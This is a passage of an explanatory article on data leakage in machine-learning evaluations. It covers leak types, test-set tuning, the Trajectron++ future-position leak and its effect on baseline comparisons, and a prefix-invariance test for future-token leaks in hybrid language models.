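# Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Baselines and How Fixing It Changes Comparisons

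## What a leak is and how it distorts a comparison

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. A leak makes the model's score overstate its ability. Suppose a program forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, and its inputs accidentally include tomorrow's measured temperatures. It will look very accurate in testing but do worse in real use, because those temperatures will not have been measured yet.

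Leaks are common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, compiled reviews that had found leaks in 294 papers from 17 fields. Leaks are particularly harmful in comparisons. A paper that proposes a new method usually claims that it beats older ones, and this claim rests on the difference between two scores. If a leak has raised one score, the difference is wrong too. Researchers who reuse the code, the processed data or the trained model can then carry the error into later papers.

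### How researchers score and compare methods

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training data. A model can fit these examples by memorising them, so researchers score the finished model on test data, which are examples held back from training. They usually also hold back a third set, the validation data, to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of the model or the length of training. They try several values and keep whichever scores best on the validation data. They should use the test data only once, after making these choices.

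A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare a new one against. It may be the strongest competing method or a deliberately simple one, and simple baselines are often harder to beat than people expect. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026), simple models built by a program matched or beat the published deep-learning method on 12 of 36 tasks.

Researchers can copy a baseline's score from the old paper. This is quick, but the old paper may have used other data, another split or another measure, and it has no score for a new dataset. So researchers often run the official implementation, the code that the method's developers released, or load a checkpoint, a saved set of trained weights. If the old code is missing or belongs to a different software framework, they write a reimplementation. Rerunning a baseline in any of these ways takes time, and many people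 skip it. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on language models with downloadable weights and found 8 whose teams had rerun the models they compared against under one setup.

Here, a comparison is fair if all methods are tested under the same valid conditions. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating a baseline the same way as the new method, including giving it an equal budget for tuning. *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks* (2026) lists the conditions for one set of experiments: identical code around the component under study, similar model sizes, the official data splits, and no model selection by test score. However, it takes its baseline numbers from the original publications. This is defensible if the conditions match, but they tend not to when nobody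 reruns the baselines.

A comparison can be unfair without any leak if the methods are tested with different information. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) describes two valid ways of testing predictions from databases. One cuts off the data at a fixed date, and the other also admits records that entered the database between that date and the moment of prediction. Scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other. A fairness fix is a correction that puts every method under the same valid conditions.

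### Eight types of leak

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that arises from how people collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. They distinguish eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers grade a diagnostic model on the same patients it learned from. |
| Preprocessing of training and test data together | Researchers duplicate rare cases to balance the data and only then split it, so copies of one case land on both sides. |
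| Feature selection on training and test data together | Researchers pick the genes that best track a disease in all patients, test patients included. |
| Duplicates | The same record sits in the training data and in the test data. |
| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure partly from the patient's use of blood-pressure drugs. |
| Temporal leakage | A model learns from the years 2015 to 2020 and then "predicts" 2012. |
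| Dependence between training and test data | Tissue images of one patient appear on both sides, while the claim concerns new patients. |
| Sampling bias in the test data | A study of autism detection leaves out the borderline cases. |

The first four are failures to keep the test data separate from the training data. Detecting illegitimate features requires knowledge of the subject, because no program can detect that a drug prescription gives away a diagnosis. Temporal leakage is future leakage caused by a bad split. Future leakage also occurs within a single example, when an input contains something measured after the moment of prediction. Sampling bias is least like a leak in the everyday sense, since no forbidden information reaches the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces a spurious relationship and an inflated score, and they note that earlier classifications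 left it out.

Types of leak differ widely in how much they change a model's score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 pairs of experiments. Both experiments in a pair used the same data, split and model, but only one had a leak. The measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (50% is guessing, 100% is perfect). Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised AUC by an average of 1.52 percentage points, and using the test labels to select features raised it by 1.93. Rescaling all the data before the split had almost no effect, nor did filling gaps with medians from the whole dataset. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) also found no measurable effect from rescaling across 2,047 datasets.

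The largest effect in Sharma's experiments, 2.42 points, came from target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome in that category. If a category holds *c* rows and the average includes the test rows, each test row's own outcome leaks into the model's input, where it makes up roughly 1/*c* of the encoded value. Sharma used categories unrelated to the outcome, so any gain had to be false. The false gain was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 with fifty.

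These results don't justify filling gaps carelessly. Sharma and Roth mostly worked with ordinary tables and random splits, and Sharma filled gaps with simple medians. In research on predicting civil wars, Kapoor and Narayanan found four false claims of superiority, three of which arose because missing values were filled in incorrectly. Sharma still advises splitting the data first, then fitting every data-dependent step on the training portion alone.

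### Errors that look like leaks

Test-set tuning is the problem most similar to a leak. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own program, Orcetra, which automatically searches for a good model for a given table. Orcetra had beaten two established competitors on 57.1% of 513 datasets. It trained each candidate model only on training data, but it scored every candidate on the test data and reported the best score. The competitors chose their models on training data and used the test data once. Each candidate's score was an unbiased but noisy estimate. The maximum of many such estimates is too high on average, because the top candidate usually owes part of its score to luck. Choosing on validation data removes the problem, because luck in the validation scores does not carry over to the test data.

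Researchers differ on whether test-set tuning counts as leakage. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, use the word for any influence of test information on a model's development, including tuning, and Roth calls test-set tuning "selection leakage". Separating the two helps in an audit because a leak puts forbidden information in the model's data, while test-set tuning is a fault in how somebody picked the winner and can occur even when the data is clean.

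Estimates of how much leakage inflates scores vary considerably. Roth found that picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised AUC by 4.0 points on average, while Zhang and Zhao measured an increase of at most 0.27 points in accuracy. The two studies used different metrics and made different comparisons. Roth compared the winner with a configuration drawn at random, so some of the 4.0 points came from choosing a configuration that really was better. Zhang and Zhao compared what the same search would have reported under each selection rule, and found that candidates scored on the same test rows share most of the chance error in their scores.

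Orcetra also had a coding bug. It checked the clock before starting each candidate but never stopped one that was running, so it used a median of 120 seconds on a 60-second budget. Extra computing time is an unfair advantage, but it reveals nothing about the answers, so it is not a leak. When Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults on a subset of the datasets, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. The leak, which was in the selection rule, accounted for 4.8 points of that fall, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest.

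Scores also vary by chance. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed fixes them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one language model three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point spread was larger than every effect of data and training recipe they had measured until then. They compare this to measuring one object twice, to learn how precise the ruler is, before claiming that two objects differ in length. Small tests make the problem worse. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out that on a mathematics test of 30 questions, one more correct answer adds over 3 points.

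If a single run's score has standard deviation σ, the difference between two independent runs has variance 2σ², as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets out. The scores of two single runs must therefore differ by about 2.8σ to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and by more if σ is itself a rough estimate. With the σ of 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, the threshold is about 12 points. Averaging over more runs lowers this threshold but does not remove the error caused by a leak, because every run of leaky code contains the same leak.

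### The gap formula

Write each reported score as the true score plus an error, where the true score is what the method would get under valid conditions. Subtracting the baseline's score from the new method's gives

reported gap = true gap + (error of new method − error of baseline)

Only the difference between the errors affects the comparison. The ranking is wrong when that difference is larger than the true gap and has the opposite sign. The numbers in this table are invented accuracies in percent, with the new method first and the baseline second.

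| Situation | True scores | Errors | Reported scores | True gap | Reported gap | Ranking after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak only in the baseline, large | 80, 78 | 0, +5 | 80, 83 | +2 | −3 | flips |
| Leak only in the baseline, small | 80, 78 | 0, +1 | 80, 79 | +2 | +1 | survives |
| Leak only in the new method, which is better | 80, 78 | +5, 0 | 85, 78 | +2 | +7 | survives |
| Leak only in the new method, which is worse | 76, 78 | +5, 0 | 81, 78 | −2 | +3 | flips |
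| Leak in both, equal effect | 80, 78 | +5, +5 | 85, 83 | +2 | +2 | survives |
| Leak in both, unequal effect | 80, 78 | +1, +5 | 81, 83 | +2 | −2 | flips |
| Understated baseline, new method better | 80, 78 | 0, −5 | 80, 73 | +2 | +7 | survives |
| Understated baseline, new method worse | 76, 78 | 0, −5 | 76, 73 | −2 | +3 | flips |

A leak only in the baseline hides progress. A new method without a leak looks no better than the old one, or worse, and its developers may never publish it. A leak only in the new method exaggerates progress, and so does an understated baseline. Both produce the same gaps in the table, +7 and +3, so a reader who knows only the gap cannot tell which error caused it. Correcting the error shows which it was, because the correction lowers the new method's score in the first case and raises the baseline's in the second.

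A leak shared by two methods cancels out only if both gain equally from it, and Sharma's experiments show that they often do not. Copied test rows raised the AUC of random forests, which combine many decision trees and memorise easily, by 2.55 points. They raised the AUC of logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, by 0.65, so the leak gave the forest a false advantage of 1.9 points. The more flexible model does not always gain more. When features were chosen using the test labels, logistic regression gained about 2.5 points and the forest only 0.74. Using the same code for every method therefore does not prevent the distortion, and one cannot tell which method a shared leak favours without running the correction.

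Baselines can be understated without a leak, and this seems to be very common. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) collected results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked items. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% listed at least one result significantly worse than a value already on record for the same method. However, the recorded value may be higher because of different test conditions, as Ritzert acknowledges, or because of a leak.

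A baseline can be too low for mundane reasons. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains language models by rewarding their answers, and found starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised tests. They suspect the causes were answer formats, misread answers, poor sampling settings and limits on output length. A baseline can also be too low because nobody ran it. The first version of *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026), a paper on maintaining a search index, estimated the effect of one repair pass by drawing a straight line between the results for zero and four passes. The estimate for one pass was 25% of the achievable improvement, but the actual run gave 50.6%. The new method's apparent gain had come from this underestimate.

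For some measures, such as the distance between a predicted and an actual position, lower is better. The formula still holds, but the signs reverse: a leak makes the error term negative, and a negative gap favours the new method. For example, again with invented numbers, if the new method is truly off by 0.50 metres and the baseline by 0.55, the true gap is −0.05. A leak that lowers the baseline's figure by 0.10, to 0.45, changes the reported gap to +0.05, which makes the new method look worse. In Sharma's experiments, the leaks with large effects raised accuracy by 1.18 to 2.21 points and lowered log loss, a penalty for confident wrong predictions, by 0.055 to 0.087.

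### Reported, reproduced and corrected scores

A reimplementation audit checks a published result by rerunning, reading or rewriting its code. It can produce three different scores for one method. The reported score is the one printed in the paper. The reproduced score comes from running the paper's code unchanged. The corrected score comes from running the code after fixing the error.

Comparing the reported and reproduced scores shows whether the paper's result can be reproduced. Small differences are normal. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's accuracy varied by up to 8% on the 30-question test. The difference between the reproduced and corrected scores measures the effect of the error, provided nothing else changed. A close match between reported and reproduced scores is not evidence that the result is valid, because rerunning leaky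 code reproduces the leak. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct.

Mixing leaky and corrected scores in one table distorts the comparison. Suppose a leak adds 5 points to both methods, so the new method scores 85 instead of 80 and the baseline scores 83 instead of 78. The new method leads by 2 points whether both scores are corrected or neither is. If an auditor corrects only the new method and copies the baseline from its paper, the table shows 80 against 83, and the better method appears to lose. If the auditor corrects only the baseline, the table shows 85 against 78, and the lead grows to 7 points.

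Zhang and Zhao nearly published such a mixture. A partial re-run of their experiments was in the same folder as the original results, and merging the files raised Orcetra's win rate from 57.1% to 61.2%. Orcetra's scores had not changed on 117 of the 131 re-run datasets, but its competitors had done worse on a machine that was busier that day.

Critics can make the same mistake. Chandak and colleagues compared the scores that the seven papers reported after training with starting scores from other people's evaluations. This is good evidence that the papers understated their baselines, but it can't establish how much the training helped, since a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too. Measuring that requires running the starting and trained models under the same setup, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did for a family of models called OpenRS. They found no statistically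 significant improvement over the starting model, although the original report had claimed gains of 10 to 15%.

A corrected score is still an estimate, because an audit removes only the errors that someone has found. Roth notes that even the clean runs in his experiments do not give the true performance, which nobody can observe on real data. Choosing among several models leaves some bias, and a random split can put related records in both the training and test sets.

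## Pedestrian prediction: speeds computed from future positions

Predicting where people will walk can help a robot or self-driving car avoid them. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) presented a prediction model that became a common baseline. Its early code leaked future information into the model's input. The input included each walker's past speed and acceleration, but the code calculated some of these values from positions the model was supposed to predict.

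The error could spread because many people reused the code. By May 2025, GitHub listed 195 copies of the official repository from Stanford ASL, a robotics laboratory.

### The task and its error measures

Researchers usually test these programs on ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings from five scenes (ETH, Hotel, Univ, Zara1 and Zara2). The recordings give each person's position every 0.4 seconds. The program is given 8 positions (3.2 seconds) and predicts the next 12 (4.8 seconds). Researchers train it on four scenes and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each scene has been the test scene once. The main score is the average over the five tests.

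The two standard measures are the average displacement error (ADE), which is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over all 12 steps, and the final displacement error (FDE), which is the distance at the twelfth step. Both are in metres, and lower is better.

Nobody can know whether a person will turn left or right, so most models predict several possible paths. Under "best-of-20" scoring, a model draws 20 paths and only the one closest to the true path counts. Choosing that path requires knowing the true one, which is acceptable for a comparison as long as every method gets 20 tries. Some papers also score the single path to which the model assigns the highest probability, which is a harder test.

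Salzmann and colleagues reported a best-of-20 ADE of 0.19 and FDE of 0.41, and average errors 55 to 60% below those of the previous best method.

### How future positions entered the inputs

The recordings contain only positions, so the code has to calculate speeds and accelerations. The early Trajectron++ code passed a person's whole track to `gradient`, a function in the numerical library NumPy, and only afterwards cut the track into past and future. At every point except the two ends of a track, this function uses the neighbours on both sides. With *x*[*t*] for the position at step *t* and *dt* for the 0.4 seconds between steps, the speed is

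v[t] = (x[t+1] − x[t−1]) / (2 dt)

This is a sensible formula for analysing a finished recording, and usually a more accurate one than looking only backwards. In forecasting it fails at step 8, the last observed moment, because *x*[9] is the first position the model has to predict. The code then applied the same function to the speeds to get accelerations:

a[8] = (v[9] − v[7]) / (2 dt) = (x[10] − 2x[8] + x[6]) / (4 dt²)

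The last speed therefore reaches one step into the future and the last acceleration reaches two. Anyone who has these values and the past positions can solve for the first two answers exactly:

x[9] = x[7] + 2 dt · v[8]

x[10] = 2x[8] − x[6] + 4 dt² · a[8]

Nobody gave the model these equations, but training rewards it for picking up the pattern.

Suppose someone walks in a straight line, and their last three observed positions are 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8 metres. They then stop, so their next two positions are both 0.8 metres.

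| At the last observed moment | From past positions only | From the whole track |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 1.0 m/s | (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.8 = 0.5 m/s |
| Acceleration | (1.0 − 1.0) / 0.4 = 0 m/s² | (0.8 − 1.6 + 0.0) / 0.64 = −1.25 m/s² |

The past positions show a person walking steadily at 1.0 m/s, with no sign of stopping, but the leaky values show the same person already slowing down sharply.

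The two leaked positions help mainly by showing how the person is moving 0.8 seconds later, since the first of the twelve steps are the easiest to predict anyway. If the walker in the example stays still, a simple forecast that continues at 1.0 m/s is wrong by 0.4 metres at the first step and 4.8 metres at the twelfth, for an ADE of 2.6 metres. A forecast that recovers the two leaked positions can detect that the person has stopped, and its error is zero. The same calculation applies to both coordinates on the ground, so the leak also reveals turns. It reveals least about people who keep walking straight ahead at the same speed, because the simple forecast is already right for them.

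Checking the split would not have exposed this error, because the training and test scenes were separate and every example in both sets contained the leak.

A model can legitimately use future positions during training, because it can only learn to predict from true outcomes. *SocialVAE* (Xu, Hayet and Karamouzas, 2022) has a component that reads the whole true path during training but is switched off for testing. *SocialVAE* also computes speed from the step just completed, *x*[*t*] − *x*[*t*−1], and acceleration from the change between the last two steps. For the walker above, this gives a speed of 0.4 metres per step and zero acceleration, so neither value reveals the coming stop. Cutting the track before calling `gradient` would also have prevented the leak, because at the end of a track the function uses only the current and earlier positions.

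### DisDis inherits the leak

Users reported the fault in at least three issues on the Trajectron++ repository, and the current code no longer has it. However, the eccv2020 branch, named after the conference where the paper appeared, had the leaky code. Stanford ASL warns in its instructions that the main branch will change over time, so researchers who wanted the code behind the published results had good reason to choose eccv2020.

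Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) built on that branch with DisDis, a method introduced in *Personalized Trajectory Prediction via Distribution Discrimination*. DisDis keeps the Trajectron++ network, with some simplifications, but trains it to give similar internal codes to people who move similarly and different codes to people who don't. This was meant to make the most probable paths more accurate, so that a car would need to consider fewer of them.

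In April 2022 Inhwan Bae ran the DisDis evaluation code on data files from Trajectron++ and got somewhat different results from those in the paper. He traced the difference to the line that calls `gradient`. In the GitHub thread *Issues in dataset preprocessing and ADE/FDE results* (Bae, 2022), he explained that the code used two future positions, and he posted new scores from a corrected and retrained model. He also pointed out that the paper's comparison was unfair because DisDis had the leak, while the three older methods it was compared with, Social-GAN, STGAT and Social-STGCNN, read their data through different code.

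Retraining was necessary because the old model had learned to rely on the leaked values. The correction also required new data files, because the evaluation described in the DisDis repository uses saved models and processed files. Editing the faulty line has no effect until the data files are regenerated.

The DisDis team thanked Bae, reran their experiments and updated the paper. The July 2022 version lists the corrected best-of-20 scores beside the old ones.

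| Method | ADE / FDE, first version | ADE / FDE, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.32 / 0.55 |
| DisDis | 0.17 / 0.37 | 0.26 / 0.47 |

DisDis still beats the baseline it builds on, Trajectron++, so the main conclusion holds. Its lead grew from 0.02 to 0.06 metres in ADE and from 0.04 to 0.08 in FDE. The leak had lowered the baseline's ADE by 0.13 and DisDis's by 0.09, so it had hidden about 0.04 metres of the improvement. This estimate is rough because the old Trajectron++ scores are identical to those in the original paper. The team may have copied them, and a difference in setup could then account for some of the 0.04.

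DisDis's lead over the older methods shrank. Its advantage in ADE over STGAT, which scored 0.43, fell from 0.26 to 0.17 metres. The change is larger for the single most probable path, which DisDis was meant to improve. The next table compares the first version's ADE with that of Bae's retrained model and includes the best of the three older methods in each scene.

| Scene | Best older method | DisDis with leak | DisDis corrected |
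|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.98 (Social-GAN) | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| Hotel | 0.59 (STGAT) | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Univ | 0.64 (Social-GAN) | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Zara1 | 0.47 (Social-GAN) | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Zara2 | 0.39 (Social-GAN) | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.62 (Social-GAN) | 0.36 | 0.55 |

DisDis's average error was 42% below Social-GAN's with the leak and 11% below after correction. On the ETH scene, the corrected DisDis had a higher error than Social-GAN. Bae's summary, that DisDis still performed much better than comparable models, fits the best-of-20 scores better than these results.

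The reversal on ETH is only weak evidence against DisDis, because the difference is 0.04 metres on one scene and another training run might erase it. Bae also kept the original settings and noted that tuning them could improve the results. Those settings came from experiments on leaky data, which gave the model information from two steps ahead, so they may not be the best settings once the leak is fixed.

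### Corrected Trajectron++ scores in later papers

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MGF*, give a second corrected score for Trajectron++, with an ADE of 0.31 and an FDE of 0.52. They present a forecasting model that starts from typical patterns of movement, such as walking straight or turning left. In an appendix, they warn that an early version of Trajectron++ misused the `gradient` function, which gave the model access to future information and led several studies built on it to report better results. Their results table cites one of the GitHub issues as the reason for updating two baselines, Trajectron++ and the 2022 method MID. Three of MID's developers had also worked on DisDis.

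The two corrected scores agree closely, although the DisDis paper used a simplified network. The scores in the MGF paper are 63% higher than the originally reported figures in ADE and 27% higher in FDE, and those in the DisDis paper are 53% and 27% higher. We would expect ADE to change more if the leak is at the start of the predicted path. Such a leak makes the first positions very easy to predict, which lowers the average error over all 12 steps, but it helps less in predicting the position 4.8 seconds ahead.

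Trajectron++ still improved substantially on some earlier methods. After correction, its ADE is 28% below STGAT's, compared with 56% before, and its FDE is 37% below, compared with 51% before. Its position among newer methods changed much more. These are the averages that Chen, Cao and colleagues list, with the old Trajectron++ scores added for comparison.

| Method | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, leaky | 0.19 | 0.41 |
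| MGF | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| EqMotion | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| GroupNet | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| PECNet | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| FlowChain | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Trajectron++, corrected | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| MID, corrected | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| STGAT | 0.43 | 0.83 |

With its leaky score, Trajectron++, from 2020, would have had the lowest ADE in a 2024 table, ahead of six methods that beat its corrected score. The correction has a smaller effect on FDE, because MGF, EqMotion and AgentFormer already beat the leaky score. Among methods from 2020, the correction moves PECNet ahead of Trajectron++ on both measures.

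MGF uses a Trajectron++ component and follows Trajectron++'s data processing, so comparing it with the corrected baseline is fair only if MGF's inputs also came from the corrected code.

Chen, Cao and colleagues found that papers use ETH/UCY in incompatible ways, which is another reason, apart from the leak, to distrust small gaps in this table. Some papers sample the ETH recording so that it has 5,492 frames, and others use a version with 8,908. Papers also differ in which parts of the recordings they use for training, validation and testing, and a few supply processed data without the originals or the processing code. Many papers nevertheless copy results from one another into a single table. Chen, Cao and colleagues used the most common convention for their comparison.

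*TrajFlow* (2023) also uses 8 observed and 12 predicted positions, but it reports an ADE of 0.41 and an FDE of 0.66 for Trajectron++, worse than either corrected score above. MID has an ADE of 0.59 and an FDE of 1.08. PECNet's ADE is 2.39, about eight times its value in the MGF table and far worse than that of Trajectron++. The narrow lead that PECNet gains from the leak correction therefore depends on the rest of the setup. The leak does not explain the differences between the two tables, since PECNet's score changed the most.

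In June 2026, the *Trajectron++* page on Wizwand, a site that collects results from papers, still listed the program's old average ADE of 0.19 alongside 0.31. A researcher who chooses the lower error as a baseline will be using the leaky figure, 0.19.

Other work based on Trajectron++ may contain the same error without anyone having noticed. Sen, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated experiments on Social-NCE, a training method that teaches forecasting models to avoid predicting collisions. When they added it to Trajectron++ using the published code, they got an average FDE of 0.403, compared with 0.398 in the original paper. The result was successfully reproduced, and they took this as support for the paper's claims.

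But both numbers are close to the leaky Trajectron++ score of 0.41 and well below the corrected 0.52 to 0.55. Sen and colleagues also found that adding Social-NCE barely changed the FDE, so the method is unlikely to account for the difference. The leak is therefore a plausible explanation, but only inspecting the data processing could confirm it. A leak would not necessarily undermine the paper's main claim, which concerns collisions. Sen and colleagues measured a 35.7% reduction in the collision rate. If their model used leaked positions, the reduction might be larger or smaller without them.

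### An unexplained gap on driving data

In *Smooth-Trajectron++*, Westerhout, Schumann and Zgonnikov (2023) found a much larger discrepancy on a different dataset, nuScenes, which has 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore with positions every half second. When they trained Trajectron++ with the public code and published settings, the errors were far higher than Salzmann and colleagues had reported. The table gives the FDE of the most probable path, in metres, for forecasts of different lengths.

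| Forecast length | Pedestrians, reported | Pedestrians, reproduced | Vehicles, reported | Vehicles, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.014 | 0.168 | 0.07 | 0.430 |
| 2 s | 0.17 | 0.369 | 0.45 | 1.168 |
| 3 s | 0.37 | 0.608 | 1.14 | 2.323 |
| 4 s | 0.62 | 0.886 | 2.20 | 3.868 |

Westerhout and colleagues suggest possible causes: a different version of nuScenes, settings that differ from those in the paper, or mistakes in their reproduction, for example in downloading the data or installing software. They don't mention the `gradient` error.

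The differences between the reported and reproduced scores would fit that error. On nuScenes, two steps ahead means one second ahead, where the scores differ most in relative terms. The reproduced error for pedestrians is 12 times the reported one at one second and 1.4 times at four seconds. The reported one-second error of 1.4 centimetres is also remarkably small for a forecast of someone's position. But any difference in the inputs could matter most for short forecasts, because their errors are small to begin with, and nobody in this exchange tested whether the leak caused the gap. Running the old and the corrected processing on the same version of nuScenes, with all other settings equal, would show how much of the gap the leak explains.

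Whether the new method beat the baseline depended on which baseline score was used. Westerhout and colleagues had modified Trajectron++ so that its attention to neighbouring people and cars changes more smoothly over time. Their best version had a pedestrian error of 0.842 metres at four seconds, lower than the reproduced baseline's 0.886 but much higher than the reported 0.62. They printed both baseline scores and based their conclusion on the reproduced one. That was the fairer choice, whatever caused the gap between the two scores, because they had trained the reproduced baseline and their own model on the same data with the same code.

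## Language models: rewritten code that lets later words affect earlier ones

Future leakage can also come from a model's own code. In the Trajectron++ case, the data preparation put future positions into the input. A language model's input during training and testing normally contains the whole text, including the words it has to predict, so the model's internal calculations must keep later words from influencing earlier predictions.

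A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers score these predictions with the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to 90% would reduce the loss to 0.11 and the perplexity to 1.11.

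To save time, programs score all positions of a text in one pass. For "The cat sat down", the model predicts "cat" from "The", "sat" from "The cat" and "down" from "The cat sat". The answer to each prediction is therefore in the input, one place to the right. The calculation at position *t* may use only the tokens up to and including *t*, and a model that meets this condition is called causal. If information from position *t*+1 reaches position *t*, the model learns to use it, and the loss falls. The program doesn't crash, and the training records look unusually good. The problem appears when the model writes new text, because there are no later tokens to use.

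Most language models rely on attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. A mask sets the weights of later positions to zero, so programmers often check for leaks by inspecting the mask. That check is not enough for hybrid models, which combine attention with other components such as state-space layers. A state-space layer needs no mask because it works from left to right and carries a summary of the text forward, but a sum or average that wrongly includes later positions can leak information even if every mask is correct.

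In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) presented a test for such leaks and found one in the code of two released models. They work at VIDRAFT, a Seoul company that releases its own hybrid models, and developed the test after finding three leaks in the company's code. In one, two shifts that were each correct on their own combined to expose the next token. None of the three caused an obvious anomaly during training.

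### The prefix-invariance test

A prefix is the beginning of a text, up to some position. A model has prefix invariance if changing the text after the prefix leaves all of the model's internal values within the prefix unchanged. Write h(x, k, t) for the numbers that layer *k* produces at position *t* of text *x*. For any two texts *x* and *y*, the condition is

if x[i] = y[i] for every i ≤ t, then h(x, k, t) = h(y, k, t) for every layer k

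The test looks for violations in five steps:

1. Generate a random sequence of tokens.
2. Copy it and replace only the last token.
3. Run the model on both sequences and record the output of every layer. Turn off caching (the reuse of stored results), so that both runs perform the same calculations.
4. For each layer, find the largest difference between the two runs at any position before the last. The last position doesn't count, because its input really did change.
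5. If this difference exceeds a small threshold in any layer, report a leak and name the first such layer. Kim and colleagues used a threshold of 0.000001.

In an invented three-layer model, each token is a single number. Layer 1 computes a running total, which is causal. Layer 2 subtracts the average over the whole sequence, which is not causal because it lets later tokens affect earlier ones. Layer 3 doubles every number.

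| | Input 1, 3, 3 | Input 1, 3, 6 | Largest difference at the first two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 4, 10 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | −3, 0, 3 | −4, −1, 5 | 1 |
| Layer 3 | −6, 0, 6 | −8, −2, 10 | 2 |

The leak is in layer 2. Layer 3 shows a larger difference only because it doubles the numbers it receives. This is why the test reports the first affected layer rather than the one with the largest difference.

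In a causal model, the computer does identical arithmetic on the prefix both times, so the differences should be exactly zero. Kim and colleagues confirmed this bit for bit on four models. Any threshold from 0.000001 to 0.001 therefore gave the same results. On a model with 135 million weights, the test took at most half a second on an ordinary processor.

### Planted faults and competing checks

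To check the test, Kim and colleagues planted faults in eight public models. They used eight kinds of fault and placed each at three depths in every model, for 192 trials. Some faults moved a layer's output one position earlier. Others mixed in an average over the whole text or copied information from the last position to all the others. The test identified the correct layer in every trial.

Inspecting the attention masks found none of the faults. The experiment's design partly guaranteed this result, because every fault changed a layer's output and left the mask settings alone. The result shows that mask inspection misses leaks elsewhere in a model, but it does not show how well inspection detects a wrong mask. Two of the eight models had no attention mask to inspect.

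Kim and colleagues also compared their test with six other checks, using 96 planted faults in four models.

| Check | Method | Faults detected | Correct layer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix invariance | Change the last token and compare every layer | 96 of 96 | 96 |
| Final outputs | Change the last token and compare only the model's final outputs | 96 of 96 | 0 |
| Resampling | Try three random replacements for the last token and compare final outputs | 96 of 96 | 0 |
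| Gradients | Calculate how strongly earlier outputs respond to tiny changes at later positions | 96 of 96 | 96 |
| Shuffled ending | Shuffle the second half of the text and compare the loss on the first half | 71 of 96 | 0 |
| Mask inspection | Read the mask settings | 0 of 96 | 0 |
| Cache comparison | Compare token-by-token processing with a single pass | 24 of 24 (one model only) | 0 |

Comparing final outputs is enough to show whether a model leaks, and some developers were already doing it. *FBS* (2026), which describes a language model with a component for previewing upcoming text, includes tests that change the end of a text and check that the earlier outputs stay the same. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) describes a similar check and one based on gradients. Comparing layer by layer also shows a programmer where to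 look for the leak, which matters in a model with dozens of layers.

The gradient check located the faults equally well, but it uses more memory and needs gradient calculations to work in every component, and some compressed models do not support them. A gradient can also be zero at one point even though the output depends on the input.

The shuffled-ending check missed nearly all the leaks that reach only one token ahead. It scores predictions in the first half of the text, where a one-token leak reveals only other first-half tokens, which the shuffle leaves unchanged. This gap is serious because the next token is the one the model is supposed to predict. The cache comparison wrongly flagged a correct model because the two ways of processing the text round numbers differently.

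### The defect in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H

The leak in released models was in Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used library that contains reimplementations of many organisations' models. It affected Zyphra's Zamba2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which are both hybrids. According to the library's documentation page, *Zamba2*, that model has a shared attention layer after every six state-space blocks.

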